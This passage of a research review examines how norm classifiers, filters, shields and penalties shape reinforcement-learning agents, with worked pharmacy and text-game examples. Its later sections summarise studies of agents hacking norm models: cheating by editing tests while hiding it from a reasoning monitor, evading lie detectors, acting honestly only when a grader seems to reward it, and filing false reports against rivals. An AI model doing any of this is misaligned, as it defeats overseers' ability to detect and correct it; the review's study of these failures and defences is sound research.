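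The share of protective actions makes training for confidentiality look less effective than it was. On the large network, the confidentiality-trained defender had a damage score of 0.35, close to the mixed policy's 0.31 and well below the 0.61 of the defender with no bonus. Training for availability, however, left the damage score at 0.61, the same as with no bonus, while the adaptive version scored 0.08.

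The adaptive version also addresses the main weakness of a fixed mixture. Against an attacker that left the protected servers alone, the adaptive defender scored −731 on the small network, almost the same as the ordinary defender's −729, while the fixed mixture scored −804. A norm filter could similarly avoid interfering unless the classifier flags the agent's preferred action. But it would have to act before the theft, while the adaptive defender reacts only after a server has been hit.

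### Training with the same filter

An agent trained without a filter plans as if the filter didn't exist, so it may keep attempting a theft that the filter blocks. Control engineers call this chattering, where the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes it back each time.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone's controller trained without the safety filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. They also tried penalising the controller in proportion to each correction the filter made, and starting every practice run from a state that the filter could keep safe. They warn that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it.

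*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. Such a filter makes any policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so an agent trained with it can still do as well as the best safe policy, provided that it keeps the same filter after training.

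A norm classifier sometimes raises false alarms, and further training can't recover what the agent loses to them, such as the point lost when the classifier blocks the emergency cabinet.

The proof also doesn't cover how the agent behaves without the filter. As with a shield that replaces actions, the agent may never learn to stop attempting thefts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three common ways of combining learning with a filter. In one, the training signal includes the filter's corrections, so the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with the filter they will use later, and the policies learn to avoid needless overrides.

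### Comparing the options

| | Norm model in training only | Filter at decision time only | Same filter in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a norm | Retrain the agent | Replace the classifier or its weight | Replace the filter, then retrain to restore the fit |
| Extra cost per decision | None | Scoring the options | Scoring the options |
| If the filter is absent | Keeps what it learned | Acts on task reward alone | May attempt violations, unless training penalised corrections |
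| Fit between policy and filter | No filter to fit | Often poor | Good |

The more norms there are, the more retraining is needed. Training a separate agent for every combination of ten games and 15 attributes would take 150 agents, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues needed only ten agents and 15 classifiers. Retraining can still be practical for a small agent, since each Craftax run by Singh and colleagues took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor. If an agent makes millions of decisions under stable norms, training it once may take less compute than scoring every decision. But training with a learned norm model may also teach the agent where the model makes mistakes.

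A possible middle course is to train a change that the operator can remove. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) uses a small set of practice runs or demonstrations to calculate an adjustment that moves an existing agent towards a chosen behaviour. Operators can combine several adjustments or remove them. The method worked in a grid world, chess puzzles and simulated football, but the researchers didn't test it on moral norms.

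## How does each method change what the agent explores?

An agent learns what an action is worth by trying it, so during training it has to explore actions that don't yet look best. A norm model changes which actions the agent tries, so it also changes what anyone can learn about the task and the model's false alarms.

### Which violations happen during training

An agent trained with a reward penalty learns by violating the norm, and it may keep violating it after it has learned. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that an agent that keeps exploring can still violate safety. If an agent picks at random among three options on 5% of its errands, and one option is theft, it will steal on about 1.7% of errands. A larger penalty wouldn't lower that rate, because a random choice ignores the action values.

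In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but slipped into lava throughout training. Agents with an accurate shield rarely slipped, and they reached a high reward early. As with the Atari shields, this gain in reward probably wouldn't carry over to norms.

A cost with a limit starts out like a weak penalty. In the pharmacy example, when the multiplier began at zero, the agent stole nine times before it first paid. A high starting multiplier prevents those thefts, but the agent learns little about flagged actions until the multiplier falls.

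Policy shaping can reduce violations from the first step if the norm model exists before training begins. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that agents should not have to "learn that murder is bad via trial and error". Their shaped agent, CMPS, had a lower rate of immoral actions than the ordinary agent at every step of training. They measured the rate with the games' annotations, so it includes violations that the classifier missed. The agent still explores those freely, because shaping only discourages actions that the classifier flags.

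A mask prevents every violation that the norm model flags, but the agent collects no data about masked actions. For an agent that chooses its actions at random, as CALM does, shaping at a strength of 10 has almost the same effect. If the agent would otherwise take an action half the time, it takes that action, on average, less than once in 15,000 opportunities.

A filter added after training doesn't change what the agent explores during training. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their agents on task reward alone, so the agents could try any violation possible in the games. This is harmless in a text game, but a robot training in a real shop would actually steal things. On the other hand, the agent has already learned what the flagged actions are worth, so if the filter flags one by mistake, the agent can use it as soon as somebody corrects the error. It may know less about the permitted alternatives,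 because an agent that discovers early that stealing works gets little practice at paying.

### When one blocked action closes off the rest of a game

Suppose all 100 points in a game lie behind a locked door, and the only key is in an emergency cabinet. The norm model scores breaking the glass at 0.6. A mask with a threshold of 0.5 blocks that action, so the agent can never get the key and can't earn more than zero reward, however long it trains.

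Under policy shaping, 100 points would easily outweigh a reduction of 10, but the agent has to find the 100 points first. Suppose it can wait, walk away or break the glass, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ starts at 0 for all three.

| Method | Chance of breaking the glass, per visit | Average visits before the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 33% | 3 |
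| Policy shaping, λ = 2 | 6.3% | 16 |
| Policy shaping, λ = 10 | 0.002% | 44,000 |
| Mask | 0 | never |

A reward penalty makes the first try likely but discourages the next. Suppose the penalty is 3, the learning rate is 0.5 and the points are several steps beyond the cabinet. The first try brings only the penalty, so the estimate falls to −1.5 and the chance of a second try drops to 10%. Further failures lower the chance towards 2.4%, or one visit in 41. The agent still gets more opportunities to reach the points.

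*Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* (Shi, 2025) describes a bottleneck of this kind in *Zork I*, where the agent must steal a lantern to reach the next location but gets no immediate reward for taking it. In one of Shi's experiments, a planning agent with no memory of past attempts preferred to open a trapdoor, which gives an immediate reward but later leads to failure. With a memory of those failures, the agent took the lantern first.

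The 2021 results for *Zork I* suggest that blocking such thefts can reduce how much of the game the agent completes. Shaping with the oracle cut Immorality from 4.84 to 0.06, and completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57%. Shaping with the classifier left Immorality at 4.32, and the agent completed 6.49%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found no such drop in completion when they added oracle shaping to GALAD, which still completed 5.30% of the game. But that agent also kept doing harm in the game, so it may have kept stealing.

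### A better command generator finds more ways to do harm

In text games, an agent can explore only the commands that its generator proposes. CMPS+, which is CMPS with a generator trained on more transcripts, raised completion from 3.39% to 3.62% but also raised harmfulness by 46%, from 1.48 to 2.16. Ammanabrolu and colleagues give the increase in harmfulness as 31.4%, which is the same difference divided by the higher figure.

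Ammanabrolu and colleagues offer two explanations. An agent that explores more has more chances to do harm, and the extra transcripts may be biased towards harmful commands. The results for individual games fit the second explanation better. More than half of the total increase in harmfulness came from 11 games in which CMPS+ completed less than CMPS. In *Moonmist*, which accounts for a quarter of the increase, harmfulness rose from 1.77 to 5.95 while completion fell from 9.28% to 8.21%. But completion is only a rough guide to exploration, because an agent can try many new things without scoring.

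Both agents used the same classifier, so a policy shaper that works well with one generator may allow much more harm with another.

### MorAL: learning the task and the norms in turns

In *Stay Moral and Explore* (ICLR 2023), Shi, Fang and colleagues tried to keep the agent exploring while controlling how it explores. They argued that the right size for a norm penalty is hard to choose when a game seldom gives rewards, and that some immoral actions are necessary for progress. Their agent, MorAL, alternates between learning the task and learning the norms.

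MorAL has two policies. The task policy learns action values from the game's reward. The moral policy is the GPT-2 model that proposes commands and gives each one a probability. While playing, the agent mixes the two policies as in Mujtaba and colleagues' method, with a weight of 0.14 on the moral policy.

MorAL uses the norm model only in the next stage, when the agent pauses every 2,000 steps to learn from its own best episodes. It stores 50 of these, preferring episodes that reached high scores in few steps. A classifier like the one in CMPS scores every command in them, and the moral policy learns to imitate the commands, giving less weight to those with high norm scores. GALAD weights its training data the same way, but only once and on other games. MorAL repeats the process with its own successes, so the generator adapts as the agent reaches new places. A theft that helped in a good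 episode keeps some weight, so the agent can still propose it.

To protect exploration, the agent also drops the mixture and follows the task policy alone when an episode runs longer than any stored episode.

Shi and colleagues tested MorAL on 15 of the Jiminy Cricket games, each from five starting points. Shi's thesis gives these averages:

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
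|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (no norm model) | 3.35 | 4.96 | 0.68 |
| Reward penalty | 2.56 | 4.92 | 0.52 |
| CMPS | 2.23 | 4.90 | 0.45 |
| MorAL | 2.11 | 5.83 | 0.36 |
| MorAL without the mixture | 2.81 | 6.78 | 0.41 |
| MorAL without the mixture or norm weights | 3.62 | 7.16 | 0.51 |

MorAL completed 19% more than CMPS, with 5% less Immorality. The difference in Immorality comes mostly from *Zork I*, and CMPS had the lower figure in six of the 15 games. The difference in progress is harder to interpret because MorAL trained for 50,000 steps, whereas the figures for CALM and CMPS are almost identical to those Hendrycks and colleagues published for 15,000 steps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their agents had ample time to converge, but longer training may still explain part of MorAL's lead.

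Comparing the three versions of MorAL avoids this problem. Plain imitation of successful episodes produced the most progress and the most harm. Adding the norm weights cut Immorality by 22% and completion by only 5%. The mixture cut Immorality by another 25% but reduced progress by 14%. With a weight of 0.14 on the moral policy, the mixture can't lower the chance of any single command by more than 14%, so it probably also changed where the agent went or what it learned.

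In one game, CALM and MorAL broke into a kitchen and took everything, which the game requires. When each returned to the kitchen, CALM tried to take everything again, while MorAL walked on.

### A mask that makes the agent try more

A mask can also widen exploration by removing actions the agent has already tried. A language model trained with reinforcement learning often writes several answers to one prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from that prompt if all the answers are the same.

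*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in chess. In VAM, short for verbalized action masking, the prompt lists the allowed moves. The model answers eight times, and any answer that isn't on the list gets a fixed penalty. If none of the eight is the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates best, the method deletes the moves already tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. If each round produces three different moves, the model will have tried 12 moves after four rounds, whereas 32 answers to an unchanged list might have repeated the same three.

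Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 10,000 new puzzles. With the same number of answers in training, both models solved more puzzles with VAM than without it. The smaller model with VAM outperformed the larger one without it. VAM also led to better moves in full games.

VAM restores the full list the next time the position comes up, but a norm mask removes the same actions every time. A designer could combine the two by keeping flagged actions off the list and rotating the permitted ones. Rotation alone would be risky, because once "pay" and "ask the pharmacist" are off the list, theft is one of the few actions left. VAM also needs a complete list of actions and a reliable way to score them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack these.

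### Correcting false alarms during training

A softer penalty lets the agent keep trying flagged actions, but trying them doesn't correct the norm model. If the agent breaks the glass to get the key, it learns that the key opens the door but not whether people would approve, so somebody has to judge what it did.

People usually see only one kind of error. If the norm model lets a theft through, somebody may notice and correct the error, but if it wrongly blocks the cabinet, there is nothing to notice. Theorists call this problem apple tasting, after a buyer who can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) compares it to a company deciding which job applicants to interview.

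The usual remedy is to make occasional exceptions. Suppose a norm model that heard people's verdict on every action would miss $v$ violations and raise $f$ false alarms before it had learned the norm. Now suppose it hears a verdict only when the agent acts, and the system allows a flagged action with probability $p$. Over $T$ decisions, at most about $pT$ exceptions turn out to be real violations. Each false alarm lasts for $1/p$ encounters on average before an exception reveals it. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

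$$v + pT + \frac{f}{p}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } p=\sqrt{f/T}, \text{ where it equals } v + 2\sqrt{fT}$$

*Apple Tasting* (2023) credits this bound to earlier work by Helmbold and colleagues. With 10,000 decisions, five misses and four false alarms, the best rate is one exception in 50. The bound is then 405 errors, compared with nine if people judged everything. Up to 200 of the 405 are violations that the agent commits only to check flags that are correct.

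Nobody knows $f$ in advance, so a practical rule has to adjust the rate as it runs. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a rule that makes exceptions with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$, after $m$ mistakes and $t$ items tried. With three mistakes, the probability is 20% after 100 items and 2% after 10,000. The system keeps a separate count for each type of decision because some types are much more common than others. A norm model could likewise count exceptions for theft and property damage separately.

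Letting the agent sometimes override its shield has helped when the shield itself learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a shield that has no data on how likely accidents are. It can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from an untried one, so it may block the actions that would show it to be too cautious. The agent therefore takes a random action on 5% of its steps, even if the shield forbids it. When the researchers limited these random actions to permitted ones, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield permitted a single route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

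Even with these exceptions, caution reduced the agent's reward. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, the agent earned 8.27 with the learned shield and 19.86 with a shield given the true probabilities, though the chance of an unsafe episode was similar (3.9% and 4.5%). Caution didn't always make the agent safer either. In an aircraft simulation, the cautious shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had found early, because less familiar routes were rated as riskier even where they might have been safer.

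Random exceptions are harder to justify for norms because some would be thefts. A designer could allow them only in a simulation, or only for scores between 0.5 and 0.7 with a supervisor who can step in. That range includes the cabinet at 0.6 and excludes the theft at 0.9, but the agent would never test the model's confident false alarms. People can also judge a blocked action from a written description, without the agent carrying it out, although they can't judge consequences that nobody has seen. HuMAL, the successor to MorAL, collects people's feedback during training and uses it to update the norm model.

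Each update to the shield changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent has to adapt. In several of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, reward dropped after the first update and then recovered. The best update frequency depended on the task. In the gravity task, the final reward was −2.32 with an update every 250 episodes and 12.92 with one every 2,000, though updating less often also led to more unsafe episodes. In a task with sinkholes, frequent updates led to higher reward.

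The timing of a correction matters too. If the norm model stops flagging the cabinet halfway through training, the agent still has no experience of breaking the glass. It can learn what is behind the door only if it is still exploring.

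## Which methods lead agents to exploit the norm model's errors?

A norm model that misses one theft in ten does more damage if the agent can learn which thefts it misses. Suppose stealing the medicine is worth 8 to the agent, paying for it is worth 6, and each flagged theft carries a penalty of 3. If the misses were random, a theft would be worth 8 − 0.9 × 3 = 5.3 on average, so the agent would pay. But a norm model's misses follow a pattern. It might flag "take the medicine from the counter" and miss "collect the order from the counter", even when both describe the same theft. Once the agent has tried both, it learns that the second avoids the penalty and is worth the full 8, so it steals that way every time.

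Researchers call this reward hacking. With a norm model, it means behaviour that lowers the norm score without reducing real violations.

### How each method favours missed violations

A reward penalty favours any change that lowers the norm model's score, and a graded penalty guides the agent towards the model's errors. Suppose a theft earns 8 before the penalty, paying earns 6, and the penalty is three times the score. If three wordings of the same theft score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, they are worth 5.3, 5.9 and 7.1 after the penalty, while paying, which scores 0.1, is worth 5.7. Each milder wording earns more than the last, so many small updates can lead the agent from an obvious theft to one that the norm model gives a low score. A cost with a limit creates the same incentive, because the agent can meet the limit by switching to thefts with a low predicted cost.

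A mask used during training gives no such guidance. With a threshold of 0.5, it forbids the first two wordings equally, so the agent can find the third only by exploring. Once it does, the theft earns the full 8 points, compared with 7.1 under the penalty, and ordinary Q-learning makes it the agent's first choice. Lowering action values above a threshold has the same effect.

A filter added after training can't teach the agent to exploit the norm model's errors, because the agent's weights no longer change. It can still make the violations it misses more common by removing the alternatives. If 90% of the agent's probability was on flagged actions, every action that passes becomes ten times as likely. An agent that always takes the best remaining action will choose a theft the filter misses if it learned in training to value that theft above the other actions that pass.

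### How far best-of-N moves the agent

Best-of-N sampling is reranking in which the system keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. It also leaves the weights alone, and there is a limit to how far it can move the agent's policy $\pi$. If $\pi_N$ is the policy after selection, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become and averages this over the actions the new policy chooses. The bound is 0.64 for 4 candidates and 1.84 for 16.

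Many papers had treated the right side as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the right side is only an upper bound, which can be far above the true divergence when the agent has few distinct options. With two equally likely actions, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many candidates the agent writes.

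Best-of-N selection can also make any single action at most N times as likely, because the action has to appear among the N candidates to be chosen. If one draft in 10,000 is a disguised theft, best-of-16 picks it at most 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it could train the agent to commit the same theft regularly.

Within that limit, picking the best of many candidates still favours drafts that the norm model wrongly scores too low. In the next table, the system picks the draft with the lowest norm score. Half the drafts are acceptable and score 0.1, 49% are obvious violations that score 0.9, and 1% are disguised violations that score 0.01.

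| Candidates | Bound on KL divergence | Average norm score of the choice | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.09 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.04 | 63% |

The norm score improves with every increase in N, the number of candidates, but real violations are rarest when N is about six. A filter that picks the most useful draft scoring below 0.5 would select disguised violations just as often, because they pass the filter and finish the errand faster than paying does.

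The bound applies to one decision. If the system reranks 20 decisions in a row with 16 candidates each, the total divergence can reach about 37.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models of the GPT-3 generation. A large reward model stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

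With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but needed a much larger KL divergence to get there. For that reason they warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise.

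Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is that selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If true quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, only half of an apparent gain is real. This shrinks the gain but can't reverse it. The second cause, which probably explains the decline, is answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, for which its judgements no longer track quality. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so more capable agents might not follow the same curves.

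Later work confirms the pattern for best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the method eventually gets worse as N grows if the scorer is imperfect in certain ways. They also designed an alternative that avoids this decline because it does not seek higher scores beyond a set point. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under the alternative held steady. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on those problems, and finds that a different cautious method kept improving with more candidates.

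Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item most. They prove that, under common conditions, the true score either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. A designer who can get true scores for a sample of outputs can therefore search for the best N. In one of their tests, the scorer misjudged only the 5% of answers it rated highest. With about 50 or more candidates, softening the selection so that the top-scoring answer didn't always win raised the true score by 10% over ordinary best-of-N.

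The agent reranking systems described earlier used three to ten candidates, so they may well stop before the decline. Only measurement can confirm this, because the turning point depends on how often the agent proposes violations that the norm model misses. These studies also scored answer quality rather than whether actions broke a norm.

### Training against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, comes closest to directly comparing a training penalty with a decision-time filter. The researchers gave an agent programming tasks and rewarded it when all the tests passed. The agent could cheat by editing the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A GPT-4o monitor read the agent's written reasoning and flagged signs of cheating.

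In one version, the agent earned reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. Early in training, this agent solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the monitor and cheated no more often. Later, it still cheated at a substantial rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed this, and the monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the penalty didn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

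Baker and colleagues also used the same monitor as a filter. The agent wrote solutions until one passed, up to a limit of 32 attempts. Throughout training, the first accepted solution was rarely a cheat for the agent trained without the monitor. For the agent trained against the monitor, the rate of accepted cheats rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through. However, midway through training, the filter often rejected all 32 attempts by the agent trained without the monitor.

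The monitor in these tests was given only the reasoning, so the agent could evade it without changing what it did. A norm model that is given the action should be harder to evade in this way, unless the agent writes the description of the action. But in another OpenAI training run, a monitor given only actions and outputs caught 60% of the instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 95% for one that was also given the reasoning. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the norm model therefore makes cheating harder to detect.

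Training against a detector doesn't always end this way. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions that each had a truthful and a deceptive answer. A detector influenced the training labels so that truthful answers scored 1, lies it caught scored −1, and lies it missed scored 2.

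If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies at random, the expected value of a lie is

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

Lying then beats honesty only if $q$ is below one third. Yet models trained by reinforcement learning gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. At a 70% detection rate, lying at random would have been worth −0.1. The models must have found lies that the detector tended to miss, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that these models almost always evaded it.

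With a detector that caught over 90% of lies, the same training usually produced honest models. The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of trying out new ones, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. An agent trained this way has fewer chances to discover which lies the detector misses.

### When the task reward is the problem

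A monitor can become unreliable even when it is kept out of training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, without any penalty from a monitor. The models often hacked the reward while their reasoning either treated the rewarded behaviour as acceptable or became too short to reveal much. Monitors mostly missed the hacking, and a more capable monitor helped only slightly. A task reward that rewards theft could have the same effect on a norm model that reads the agent's reasoning.

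Agents may also come to care about the judge more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and used invented documents to teach one that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which finishing meant breaking a promise.

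| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved more honestly than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under that condition alone would have made the late version look safer. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor used during deployment as a grader, so an agent with this tendency might avoid theft only while it believes the norm model is monitoring it and will flag the theft. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about graders and didn't train any model against a norm classifier.

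### Does policy shaping avoid reward hacking?

A common argument for policy shaping is that the agent has nothing to hack, because a low norm score earns no reward. If shaping affects only the choice of action, the learned values contain only task reward, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer a theft that scores 0.7 over one that scores 0.9 when both are above the threshold.

The agent can still find violations that the norm model misses through the task reward. In the pharmacy, the theft that scores 0.3 is worth more under a threshold than under a graded penalty. If the lowered values also enter the learning target, shaping is equivalent to a reward penalty once learning is complete, and the agent again has an incentive to lower the score. OpenAI's result supports adding a filter after training, since the agent that did well with the filter had trained without it, but it doesn't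 settle what happens when an agent's choices are shaped while it learns.

No norm-model experiment so far seems to isolate how the choice of method affects whether agents exploit the model's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a reward penalty with policy shaping in Jiminy Cricket, but the shaping was twenty times as strong, and they reported total harm without tracking whether agents had moved towards violations that the classifier missed. The violations that remained under shaping don't by themselves show that agents exploited the classifier's errors. Suppose an ordinary agent commits 100 violations and the classifier would miss 40 of them. If the shaped agent commits only those 40, it has just stopped doing what the classifier flags, but if it commits 70 that the classifier misses, it has replaced some flagged violations with missed ones.

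The games' annotations would make it possible to count the violations that the classifier misses. A fair test would use the same classifier and equally strong penalties for both methods, train the agents long enough to find the classifier's weak spots, and compare their number of missed violations with that of an agent without a norm model. Until someone runs this test, we can claim that policy shaping removes one incentive for reward hacking, but not that it removes the incentive that comes from the task.

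### Turning enforcement against others

An agent can also gain from false alarms against its competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of language model agents that competed to market products, answer users' questions or catch fish from a shared lake. They made half of each group misaligned, either by training those agents on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice, or by prompting them to win aggressively. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent.

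In the marketing and question-answering simulations, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports, although their training included nothing about reporting. The system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as the others. In the fishing simulation, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else. This difference suggests the agents used reports strategically.

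Having a small language model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and misaligned agent. The most consistent method also tracked how reliable each reporter had been. After $v$ confirmed and $f$ false reports, a reporter's reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

A new agent starts with a reliability of 0.67. With $k = 3$, one confirmed and two false reports lower it to 3/13, or 0.23, and each further false report counts for more than the one before. Reports from unreliable agents then carry little weight. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, although no method was best in all of them.

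These agents exploited a reporting system rather than a norm classifier's score, but the same risk applies to any norm model whose input includes claims by other agents, such as "that agent stole the medicine".

### Defences and how well they work

Evaluating the agent with a separate model can reveal hacking that the training signal doesn't show. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the small reward model's score kept improving while the true score declined, and only the large model showed the decline. Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring with a detector that wasn't used for labelling, but they didn't test this. A second model helps less when it makes the same errors as the first, as language models often do on everyday norms. Combining several norm models into a single judge has the same weakness. If developers repeatedly pick whichever agent the second model scores highest, they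 also start optimising against that model.

The distribution of scores can also give a warning. In one of Cundy and Gleave's tests, 93% of a model's answers were lies, and almost all of the lies scored just low enough to pass the detector. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. With a norm model, a growing cluster of actions just below the threshold would be a reason for people to review them.

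Another defence is to retrain the norm model on the agent's recent behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve in reinforcement learning. If developers divide a run into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

$$\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ plays a similar role to $\beta$ in the best-of-N formula. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and they didn't test it in an experiment. It also leaves the errors that come from selecting for luck. For a norm model, the new labels have to include actions that it passed, because every disguised theft is among those.

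Developers can also limit how far training moves the agent from its starting policy, usually by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the strength of the penalty made a large difference when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, while a strong penalty brought deception down towards zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

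Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the right limit to the amount of training data. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Increasing the divergence beyond about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 100 therefore raises the useful divergence by only 4.6. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels rather than people.

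Limiting drift from the starting policy helps only if that policy already behaves well. Cundy and Gleave's models had been trained to be honest before the experiment, so staying close to the starting policy kept them mostly honest. An agent that learned the pharmacy errand from task reward alone steals 67% of the time, and a strict limit on drift would help preserve that behavior.

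## What should the agent do when the norm model is unsure?

A score of 0.6 for breaking the emergency cabinet suggests doubt but doesn't show its cause. The cause matters because more training data, a closer look at the scene and a question to a person each resolve a different kind of doubt.

### Where the doubt comes from

The norm model may lack data. If its training texts rarely mention emergency cabinets, the score is close to a guess, and more examples would improve it.

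The description may also leave out a fact, such as that a patient has collapsed. Training on more sentences like "I break the glass cabinet" won't help, because those sentences don't include what is happening in the pharmacy.

Or people may disagree. Suppose everyone knows all the facts and 60% still think the agent should have found the pharmacist first. A score of 0.6 is then an accurate prediction, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Norm models trained on ETHICS learn from few such cases.

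A norm model can output a middling score even when nobody is in doubt. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain the philosophical distinction between a reason that counts against an action and the overall verdict on it. If you break a promise to meet someone for dinner because you are saving a drowning child, the promise still counts against what you did, although saving the child was clearly right. Similarly, people may be certain that the agent should break the cabinet and still regret the damage, so a norm model that combines both judgements into one number may output 0.6.

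*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines two of these sources, the model's own uncertainty and uncertainty about people's preferences, and reduces the reward in proportion to both. This makes an agent less likely to pursue an uncertain reward, but applying the same rule to a norm penalty would make the agent more willing to break the norm when the model is less certain. If the full penalty for a violation is 5 points, a score of 0.6 subtracts 3 points from the value of breaking the cabinet. Halving the penalty because the score is uncertain would subtract only 1.5.

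### Why 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance

A norm model is calibrated if its scores match how often people judge actions wrong. To check this, a designer could collect 200 actions that scored about 0.6 and ask people whether each one is wrong. If people call 120 of them wrong, the model is calibrated at that score. If they call 40 wrong, a score of 0.6 means a 20% chance that people will judge the action wrong.

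A model can rank actions well and still be badly calibrated. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 0.6 into 0.36.

One common cause is training data with too many violations in it, such as the balanced data behind Mujtaba and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI classifiers. Suppose such a classifier is perfectly calibrated on that data. To get the odds of one of the rarest violations in the games, the designer has to multiply by the real ratio of violations to acceptable actions, about 100 to 20,000:

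$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{100}{20{,}000} = 0.0075$$

That is a probability of about 0.7%, so an agent that read the score as 60% would be far too cautious. If the ratio is unknown, the designer can use people's verdicts on a sample of actions to map each score to an observed rate. Like a shield's calibration set, the mapping goes out of date as the agent's behaviour changes.

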